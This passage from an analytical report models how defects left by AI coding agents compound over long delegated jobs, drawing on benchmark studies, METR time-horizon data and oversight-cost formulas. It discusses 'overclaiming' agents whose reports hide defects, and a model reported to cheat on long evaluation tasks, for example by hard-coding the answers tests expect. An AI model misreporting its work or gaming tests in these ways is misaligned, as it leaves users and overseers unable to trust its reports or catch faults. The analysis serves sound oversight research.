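*Estimating latent, dynamic processes of breast cancer tumour growth* is closer to software, because it assumes that tumours grow exponentially and that the chance of noticing one by its symptoms is proportional to its size. The average size at detection is then finite for any fixed growth rate, but larger for faster-growing tumours. The model also lets growth rates vary between patients, and its formula implies that the average over all patients is finite only if very fast growth is rare enough. By the same reasoning,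 if a few defects spread much faster than the rest, such as a wrong schema that every new feature reads, users can't count on size alone to expose defects in time.

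## Evidence on whether defects in agent-written code lead to more defects

Defects compound when existing ones lead to new ones. The compounding rate of 1% per step was only an illustration, but the argument that longer delegation makes overclaiming disproportionately harmful depends on the true rate being above zero. A project's decline over time is not enough to show compounding, because the project would also get worse if the agent added the same number of defects every day.

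### Agents extending their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 36 programs in a total of 196 stages. The stages are called checkpoints, but no human looks at the work between them. At each stage, the agent gets a new description of what the program should do and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests, and it chooses the internal design. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files and later has to add support for other languages, so an agent that ties its first version closely to Python has a lot to rewrite.

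No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages. These tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the core features alone, at 67.3%.

The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Earlier defects may have caused some of this fall, but later stages may also be harder, and stages that an agent never reached count as failures.

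Orlanski and colleagues also measured code quality in two ways. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with many branches. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options and never wrote a shared routine for them.

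For comparison, the researchers took the same measurements in 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per stage or sampled commit | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Rise in erosion per stage or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Runs or repositories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

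The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. The rates of increase are harder to compare, because a stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large old one. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a closer comparison, in which agents re-implement a project's historical commits and each release of their version is compared with the original.

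Better prompts improved the agents' initial code but did little to slow its decline in quality. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as trivial wrappers and heavy nesting, and another told the agent to plan before coding. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to end with the first prompt. The tidier code was no more correct, and GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at only 9.2% of stages with the first prompt. The two prompts raised costs by an average of 12%.

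### Steady or accelerating decline

These slopes are averages over whole runs, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether they get steeper. Runs this short could hardly show steepening. Suppose erosion starts at 0.60 and rises by 0.026 per stage, reaching 0.73 after five more stages. If it instead grew by a constant percentage to the same end point, its value halfway would be 0.662 rather than 0.665. That difference of 0.003 would be hard to detect because erosion typically varies by about 0.2 from one program to another. Both measures are also shares that can't exceed 100%, so neither could compound for long.

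Counts have no such upper limit. The average number of functions with many branches rose from 3.6 to 23.7 per program over an average of 5.4 stages. These two end points fit a constant increase of 4.5 functions per stage and a compounding increase of 53% per stage equally well. The programs were also getting bigger, which would add such functions anyway.

Deng and colleagues had agents work through 98 milestones in seven projects, with each milestone building on the agent's own earlier work. Models that score above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% here. The agents kept adding new features at a roughly constant rate, but their record at keeping old features working stopped improving. The paper also describes early bugs spreading to dependent tasks until development stalls. This may be compounding, but development could also stall because a few faults block all the tasks that depend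 on them, without causing more defects.

### The same task started from sound and faulty code

A more direct test keeps the later task the same and varies only the starting code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent worked once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. The researchers ran the same hidden tests on both attempts. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

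In one sequence, an agent's first change split its input into lines and failed the hidden tests. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

On average, agents solved later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

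The loss came mainly from code that was already faulty. In two-thirds of the cases, the agent's own starting code failed a test from an earlier task. These failures count as surviving defects because the agent never saw the tests and nobody asked it to fix anything. Agents that started from such code solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code, and only 1.9% of their attempts produced code that passed every test so far.

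When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests but had not already completed the next task, agents did 2.7 points better starting from it than from the developers' code. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better, so any disadvantage was small.

Faulty code therefore led to more faults, while working code in the agent's own style did not. SlopCodeBench reports a similar result, with almost no correlation (−0.02) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next stage. Erosion predicted the cost of the next stage slightly better (0.17), but the number of lines predicted that cost much better (0.50). For now, rising erosion is poor evidence that defects are multiplying, though untidy code may still cause trouble over longer periods than either benchmark covers.

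### Errors in the model's own context

An agent's mistakes could also lead to more mistakes even if they don't affect the code. A language model predicts what should follow the text in front of it, so a history full of mistakes might lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

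The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a mistake carried forward did not count as a new one.

The largest models were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Telling models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information.

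By contrast, when the Qwen3 models had reasoning switched on and wrote out their thinking before answering, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards correct answers may also have weakened their tendency to continue patterns in their input.

Coding agents may not share this immunity, since an agent can't extend a program without reading what it wrote before. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks, and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. Also, in many of the failures an agent repeated one mistake, which need not add new defects to the delivered work.

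Later work suggests that the problem persists. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems with failed attempts in the context. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check eliminated the effect. The result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because a failed attempt at a hard problem contains reasoning that a model can be drawn to follow, while a wrong total does not.

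*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that errors in context can mislead a model even on problems it normally answers with confidence. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without such errors barely predicted its accuracy with them. The correlation was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.52. Correct answers also influence later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that placing a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question, even without an instruction to be consistent.

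None of these experiments measured defects in code, so they don't show how fast such defects compound. They do suggest that starting a new session after a run of mistakes may help, because it removes the errors from the conversation. The faulty code remains, however, and SlopCodeBench agents' results still declined even though they began every stage without the earlier conversation.

### How long faults stay in repositories

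A defect can lead to others only while it remains in the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced the defects in 302,600 commits explicitly marked as AI-authored, from 6,299 public repositories. They ran *static analysis*, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, on the code before and after each commit. They then checked whether each new issue was still present in the latest version.

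Of 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there. The breakdown by age is more informative than the total.

| Time since the commit | Commits | Issues introduced per commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 1.2 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 1.6 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 1.4 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 1.6 | 21.3% |

About a fifth to a quarter of issues survive in every age group, whereas very few of the oldest would remain if developers removed issues at a constant rate. The simplest explanation is that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay, although the groups also differ in their projects and AI tools. In one project, an undefined variable that could crash the program lasted 42 days. In another, a network request with no time limit, added in December 2024, was still there when Liu and colleagues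 checked.

The total number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026, mostly because the number of AI commits grew. The number of issues per commit rose much less, and a change in the mix of tools or projects could explain that increase.

Nearly 90% of the issues were *code smells*, patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The AI commits fixed slightly more of these than they introduced (439,817 compared with 432,748). They introduced more correctness errors than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This is discouraging given Pan and colleagues' results, because agents slightly reduce the kind of fault that barely affects later tasks while adding to the kind that does affect them.

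These figures have no human baseline. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the flagged issues were real. Issues also counted as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the file. How long an issue survives doesn't show whether it leads to more defects. An unused variable can stay in a file for years without affecting anything else, while a wrong data format can cause damage within a week. Static analysis would often miss defects like the wrong data format, so the defects that matter most here may last longer than the average issue.

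### The dispute over the cost of late repairs

Software engineers have long believed that a fault costs far more to fix late than early. The best-known evidence is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which shows the cost rising about 100-fold before delivery in large projects. The usual explanation resembles compounding, because one mistaken sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

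*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* traced nearly every later citation of the claim to that book or related work by Boehm. The original data came from four companies in the 1970s and are unavailable for reanalysis. Other reports varied widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, while a missile-defence project found that design changes took about twice the effort of code changes.

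The paper then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their time. The median coding error took 10 minutes to fix if a code review caught it and 16 minutes if it lasted until acceptance testing, when users try the product. For errors in the requirements, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 24 in system testing. At the 90th percentile, the time rose from 42 minutes to 126. The only statistically significant increase was from 8 to 24 minutes, for planning errors that lasted until developers tested individual units of code.

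This is good evidence against a universal 100-fold increase, but much weaker evidence against compounding. The paper defined the effect it tested for as a cost greater than that of all the earlier phases combined, so a moderate rise would not have counted.

The measure of repair time could also hide the spread of a fault, because it was the time spent on a defect-removal task, such as a review or a test, divided by the number of defects fixed in it. If one fault had spread to ten places and developers logged ten defects, the time per defect might not have changed.

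Developers on these projects also checked their work often. At each phase they reviewed their own work and then had colleagues inspect it, and they removed 44% of defects before any coding began. The median project lasted 61 days, and the data stop at delivery. The compounding model also predicts that the effort of fixing defects stays nearly flat when checks are this frequent, so these projects aren't evidence of what happens when an agent works through hundreds of steps without inspection.

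### A working value for the compounding rate

We used Pan and colleagues' results to make a rough estimate of *g*. Agents that started from faulty code failed the next task 7.6 percentage points more often because of it, an average of 0.076 extra failures per faulty start. If that code contained one earlier failure and the next task took ten steps, *g* is about 0.7% per step. We guessed ten steps based on the developers' own changes, which had a median length of 17 lines. Some third tasks would have started with two earlier failures, and if all the faulty starts had two, *g* would be about 0.4%. At these rates, the longest safe interval for the overclaiming agent would be between 30 and 60 steps, compared with 22 at a rate of 1%.

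The rate, *g*, is probably lower in large projects. Pan and colleagues' projects had a median of only 1,744 lines, and 145 of the 200 later changes extended, modified or depended on an earlier one. If a tenth as much of the later work in a large project touches the faulty part, *g* falls to 0.07% or less. But *g* could be about 1.5% if those small tasks took only five steps each. A reasonable default is 0.5%, with a plausible range of 0.05% to 1.5%.

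The evidence therefore indicates that defects lead to more defects at a rate above zero, but it covers only one or two further tasks. It does not establish that the new defects cause others at the same rate, which would make the growth exponential. Linear and exponential growth look alike over short stretches. The table shows the size of a defect that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per step.

| Further steps | Steady growth | Compounding growth |
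|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 600 | 4.0 | 20 |

Pan and colleagues' sequences would fall near the top row, where no realistic experiment could distinguish the two. Some real builds go far beyond the bottom row. Liu and colleagues note that Claude made 3,957 commits to Anthropic's C compiler and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Poor patterns spread through the product that Codex wrote for OpenAI, which makes it more credible that faults spread over long builds but doesn't show whether they compound.

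To test whether one defect leads to more, researchers could plant a known fault, let an agent work for at least 300 more steps, and repeat the same tasks without the fault. The faults would be compounding if the number of extra failures in the run with the planted fault rose at an increasing rate rather than a steady one.

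## What longer task horizons do to the estimate

The values used so far for *p*, *c* and *g* describe models that will soon be out of date. A newer model should leave fewer defects per step. But its user will probably also give it longer jobs, and a defect hidden in a longer job has more work built on it before anyone checks it. Whether the user is better off depends on how much longer the jobs get and on whether all three rates improve at the same pace.

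### How fast horizons are growing

METR published its latest horizon estimates on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

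Older measurements give a similar pace. In January, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the last two figures. METR also estimated a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, added to its chart in December 2025. If we read "a work week" as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, going from 5.3 to 40 hours is almost three doublings in eleven months, or one every 3.8 months. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

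The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to rely on the work, but it is less certain. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about 13 hours under a constant hazard but only 6 hours on a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. A paper by Pranay Mahendrakar, which Zhao cites, likewise argues that the choice of hazard model barely affects the forecast 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

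METR's usual method fits this curve to each agent's results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(*t*).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The exponential trend comes from plotting the fitted horizons against model release dates, which the fit itself doesn't use. METR found that this trend described models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

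The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler varied how the human times were treated, the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

Changing the tasks affects the estimate more. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The November update adds much longer tasks, which METR needed because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old set. However, Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

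### Whether every doubling means the same

METR assumes that a task gets harder for an AI system by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible difficulty curve, shared by all 26 systems in METR's data, and it predicted results on held-out tasks better. Their curve has a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

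The critique mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie in the flat region. For the strongest models in the data, the two methods give nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each system's ability without reference to hours, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart is therefore good evidence that ability has risen steadily, even where the hours are hard to interpret.

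Their other warning, which matters more for the newest models, is that they see no reason to assume difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. If tasks of 30 and 60 hours were about equally hard, a small gain in ability could double a model's horizon while hardly changing its failure rate on an eight-hour job. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the failure rate could fall a lot while the horizon barely grew. The calculations below assume that *p* halves whenever the horizon doubles, which has not been established for horizons of a work week.

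### The same number of failures at every horizon

With a constant hazard, the expected number of failures in a job is the hazard, ln 2 / *T*₅₀, multiplied by the length of the job. For a job exactly as long as the 50% horizon, the length cancels out:

expected failures = (ln 2 / *T*₅₀) × *T*₅₀ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

A user who always delegates tasks at the model's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, averages 0.69 failures per session, whether that horizon is ten minutes or a month. A more cautious user who delegates at the 80% horizon averages 0.22. The average is −ln(chance of success), so it depends on how much risk the user accepts and not on the model.

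These are failures by the benchmark's standard. Multiplying them by six, to correct roughly for what maintainers would reject, gives about 4.2 defects per session at the 50% horizon. The overclaiming agent hides 3.3 of these, and the candid agent hides 0.8.

The 0.69 is also a minimum if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at the horizon are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The overall success rate is still 50%, but the easy tasks average 0.05 failures and the hard ones 3.0, which gives a combined average of 1.5.

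The next table compares two users of the overclaiming agent as its horizon grows. One lengthens jobs to match the horizon, and the other keeps them at eight hours. Both read one report per job, and the agent still takes 37.5 steps to do an hour of human work. The mean exposure assumes that work on the same code continues and that each later report has a fresh chance of disclosing an old defect.

| 50% horizon | Steps per job, if jobs match the horizon | Hidden defects per job | Hidden defects per 100 steps | Mean exposure | Hidden defects per job, if jobs stay at eight hours |
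|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 450 | 3.3 | 0.74 | 2,025 steps | 2.2 |
| 24 hours | 900 | 3.3 | 0.37 | 4,050 steps | 1.1 |
| 48 hours | 1,800 | 3.3 | 0.18 | 8,100 steps | 0.6 |

For the first user, each doubling of the task horizon halves the hidden defects per step but doubles the time each one stays undiscovered. Once the project has been running for a while, the average number of undiscovered defects in the code is the rate at which they arise multiplied by the average time they stay undiscovered, so the two changes cancel. That number is about 19 for the overclaiming agent and 3 for the candid one at every horizon. The user gets twice as much work from each session, though, so the same number of defects is spread over more code.

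The second user keeps jobs at eight hours and uses the whole improvement for reliability. If horizons double every 3.6 months, hidden defects in an eight-hour job would fall by 90% in a year. Most users presumably do something in between.

### Which rates have to improve together

Exposure matters most when later work compounds a defect. The average size of a defect at discovery stays finite only if *c* × (1 + *g*)ᵏ is below 1, so the highest tolerable overclaim rate is (1 + *g*)⁻ᵏ. Doubling the interval squares this limit unless *g* falls. These are the limits when *g* starts at its default of 0.5%:

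| Steps between checks | *g* stays at 0.5% | *g* falls by 30% per doubling | *g* halves per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 200 | 37% | 50% | 61% |
| 400 | 14% | 38% | 61% |
| 800 | 2% | 25% | 61% |

If *g* falls as fast as the interval grows, reports don't need to be more honest at a longer horizon than at a shorter one. But if *g* stays constant, a level of honesty that is sufficient at 100 steps is far too low at 800.

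This condition doesn't depend on the defect rate, *p*. A lower *p* means fewer defects, but each one spreads just as quickly. With *g* fixed at 0.5%, the candid agent's average defect has a size of 1.5 at discovery if the user checks every 100 steps and 3.0 if the user checks every 200. At an interval of 400 steps, the average has no limit. If *p* halves as the interval doubles from 100 to 200 steps, each session introduces the same number of defects, but each defect takes twice as much work to repair. Each session also covers twice as many steps, so the repair work per step stays the same despite the better model.

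A 40-hour job takes about 1,500 steps. With a single check at the end, the average stays finite only if *g* is below 0.11% for the candid agent and below 0.015% for the overclaiming one. The first threshold is inside the plausible range of 0.05% to 1.5%, and the second is well below it. This estimate still assumes that people keep building on the code and that large defects are no easier to notice than small ones, so it exaggerates the danger.

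As models improve, *g* might fall, because agents might notice inherited faults more often or write code in which fewer parts depend on each other. But some defects spread without any further mistake. If an agent trusts the note in the clinic's progress file and writes a flawless calendar export that relies on it, the time-zone fault still spreads, and a more capable agent would spread it sooner. Pan and colleagues' experiment gives an average over ten combinations of coding system and model, but not a trend over time. Until someone measures that trend, a cautious user should plan as if *g* were constant.

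It is no safer to assume that the overclaim rate will fall, since capability had no effect on misleading reports in OverclaimBench. Of the three rates, only *p* has good evidence of improvement, mainly from tasks that a program can grade.

### Slower progress on work that needs judgment

METR's November update included some tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, METR rated the newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a doubling time.

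The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to show. Deciding how to structure a database is partly this harder kind of task, because a design can pass every test on the day and turn out to be wrong six months later.

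Uneven progress of this kind would reduce hidden defects much less than the horizon trend implies. Suppose that half of the 1% defect rate consists of faults that an automatic check could find, and half of errors of judgment. Suppose also that the agent's reports omit 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second. If the first kind falls tenfold over a year and the second doesn't change, *p* falls to 0.55%. Hidden defects fall by only 18%, from 0.50 to 0.41 per 100 steps, and the overall *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though the agent still reports the same share of each kind. The split is invented, and the evaluation-design result suggests that judgment is improving somewhat, but the example shows that a model can become much better at checkable work and still leave its user with nearly as many hidden defects.

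### What agents achieve on work people delegate

Figures from inside OpenAI show how far results on ordinary delegated work are from the benchmark. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model.

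A 46% success rate corresponds to 0.78 expected failures per task, close to the 0.69 expected at the 50% horizon. This would put the 50% horizon for this kind of work at about 2.7 hours, slightly shorter than the three-hour tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's scale should succeed at 95% of three-hour tasks if the hazard is constant, or 86% on the Weibull curve. Researchers may have used weaker models for some of the work, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the 46% rate is so much lower.

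In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can finish some three-day tasks and still fail half of the three-hour ones, particularly if only the three-day tasks are well defined.

Results are similar under other employers' standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead the group's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

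At 37.5 steps per hour, 0.78 failures in three hours of human work is 0.7% per step. This doesn't measure *p* directly, because a researcher who has to rescue an agent knows about that problem, and some of the tasks counted as successes will have contained defects. But it supports keeping the default of 1%. Putting METR's latest horizon into the old formula, with the factor of six, would have lowered *p* to 0.3%.

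### The dispute over real-world horizons

Naam argues from the OpenAI data and similar data published by Google that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. Faisal summarizes the horizons at 80% reliability as about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam attributes much of the gap to selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier. METR similarly found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

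Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Extrapolating METR's chart to 1 September puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This comparison is weaker than the one between matching models, which gave ratios of 33 and 41, because it also includes the difference between the best model anywhere and the models these companies' staff were using.

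An addendum to the essay addresses three objections, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to place models on METR's scale, might not be the ideal measure. METR's November figures partly support this objection. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is two-thirds as long, but under a constant hazard it would be less than one-third as long. Using the 6 to 13 hours estimated above would cut Naam's largest ratios to between a quarter and a half of their size, though they would still be at least 30.

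Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether this is true. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

For a user who delegates, the most interesting objection is that some tasks are impossible for any model, because the idea is wrong or the data don't exist. A few such tasks shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 19% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at nearly all of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on very short tasks. OpenAI's two figures, 46% at about three hours and 80% at 16 minutes, fit a constant hazard if about one task in six is impossible. The 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would then be about an hour.

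The same figures also roughly fit a falling hazard with no impossible tasks, since a κ of 0.6 and a success rate of 46% at three hours imply an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes. Under either explanation, the short 80% horizon is less alarming than it looks because it mostly reflects a wide spread in difficulty. Neither explanation eliminates the gap at 50%, where the benchmark horizon is still 12 to 15 times as long as the horizon for delegated work.

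If the gap stayed this size, real horizons would still double every 3.6 months, but from a lower starting point. If it widened, *p* on real work would be falling more slowly than the benchmark suggests. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, but four months is a short period for judging a trend, especially when the mix of tasks changes as researchers try harder ones.

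### Longer runs and more of them

Running times have also grown, though apparently not as fast as horizons. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Baumann and colleagues' data, which run to September 2026, was less than a third longer than in Anthropic's data from early January. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows nearly fivefold in eight months. The comparison is rough because the two data sets cover different users. Faster models also fit more steps into each minute, so turns may have grown more in steps than in minutes. Both data sets cover people working at a keyboard, and jobs that run unattended could be much longer.

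In Anthropic's data, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. This may be a sensible way to supervise longer work, but users usually have no reason to interrupt when a defect is hidden.

Users can delegate more work by running several agents at once as well as by giving each agent longer jobs. OpenAI describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, and Udinmwen reports spending of up to $23,000 a day on agents, which at that scale produce more output than anyone reads closely.

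Suppose a user who inspects half of one agent's work starts running four agents without spending more time on inspection. The chance that the user inspects a given piece of work, *s*, drops from 0.5 to 0.125. If inspections find 60% of defects, the overclaiming agent's catch rate falls from 0.44 to 0.26, and its defects stay hidden almost twice as long. The candid agent's catch rate falls only from 0.86 to 0.82, and exposure rises by about 10%. Candid reports are therefore worth more to someone supervising many agents, even if no job gets longer.

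### Cheating on long tasks

All of these estimates depend on evaluators knowing which runs succeeded. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same basic setup, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

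The same factor of six converts the shorter horizon to a *p* of about 1% per step and the longer one to 0.04%. The expected number of defects in a 300-step job would be 2.9 or 0.1, depending on a scoring decision.

Cheating inflates success on long tasks more than on short ones, even if the agent is equally prone to cheat on both, because the agent fails more of the long tasks and so has more failures to disguise. Suppose an agent has a true horizon of 12 hours and a constant hazard rate, and that it cheats undetected to pass 30% of the tasks it would otherwise fail.

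| Length of task | Honest successes | Scored successes | Share of scored successes that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 96% | 2% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 74% | 15% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 48% | 47% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 34% | 82% |

The measured horizon is 22 hours instead of 12. If the agent disguised half of its failures, its success rate would never fall below 50% and the measured horizon would have no limit. A modest agent that often cheats can therefore have a very long measured horizon. The longest tasks best distinguish the newest models, but a recorded success on those tasks is also the weakest evidence of ability.

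To catch cheating, METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before METR settles its score. If the share of runs with undetected cheating is stable from one model to the next, the estimated horizons will be too long but the doubling time will be roughly right. If newer models cheat more often or leave fewer traces, part of the apparent growth in horizons will come from an increase in undetected cheating.

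In ordinary work, an agent that cheats on a test leaves a hidden defect. If it hard-codes the answer the test expects, the test passes but the feature still doesn't work. A user who is told only that the test passed has no reason to look further, and few users have a team of reviewers to read the agent's log afterwards.

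## How often to check, and how to audit the figures

Each check takes some of the user's time, but longer gaps between checks give hidden defects more time to cause rework. The best interval minimizes the total of checking time and rework. To find it, users need the defect rate and the catch rate, which they can estimate from their own projects.

### The cheapest interval

Let *R* be the minutes a checkpoint takes, and *w* the minutes of rework that a defect adds for each step it stays in the work. Checking then costs *R*/*k* minutes per step. Each step introduces *p* defects on average, and each defect stays for *k* × (1 / catch rate − 1/2) steps, the mean exposure worked out earlier. So

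cost per step = *R*/*k* + *p* × *w* × *k* × (1 / catch rate − 1/2).

As *k* grows, checking costs less and rework costs more. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

best *k* = √(*R* / (*p* × *w* × (1 / catch rate − 1/2))).

Suppose *R* is 60 minutes, *p* is 1% and *w* is 0.5 minutes. A step in the running example stands for 1.6 minutes of expert work, so this *w* means the user has to redo about three in ten of the later steps by hand.

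| Oversight | Catch rate | Best interval | Checking and rework per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every defect caught at the next check | 1 | 155 steps | 0.8 minutes |
| Candid agent, summary only | 0.8 | 126 steps | 0.9 minutes |
| Overclaiming agent, half of checkpoints inspected | 0.44 | 82 steps | 1.5 minutes |
| Overclaiming agent, summary only | 0.2 | 52 steps | 2.3 minutes |

On a 300-step job, the user would check about twice if every check caught every defect, and about six times if they relied on the overclaiming agent's summaries. An hour is a long time to spend on a summary, but the table uses the same *R* throughout to isolate the effect of the catch rate. If reading a summary took five minutes, the best interval for the overclaiming agent would be 15 steps.

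The last column also shows whether delegation is worthwhile. At 2.3 minutes per step, supervising the overclaiming agent takes 87 minutes for every hour of expert work it replaces, so the user would be better off writing the code alone. If the agent does most of the rework and the user's share of *w* falls to 0.05 minutes, the best interval is 163 steps and supervision takes 28 minutes per hour of expert work.

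The inputs don't have to be exact. An interval half or twice the best length costs only 25% more than the minimum. If the true defect rate is five times higher or lower than the user thinks, the cost is 34% above the minimum. Wrongly assuming that reports are reliable adds more. Checking the overclaiming agent every 155 steps, as if each check caught everything, costs 67% more than the minimum.

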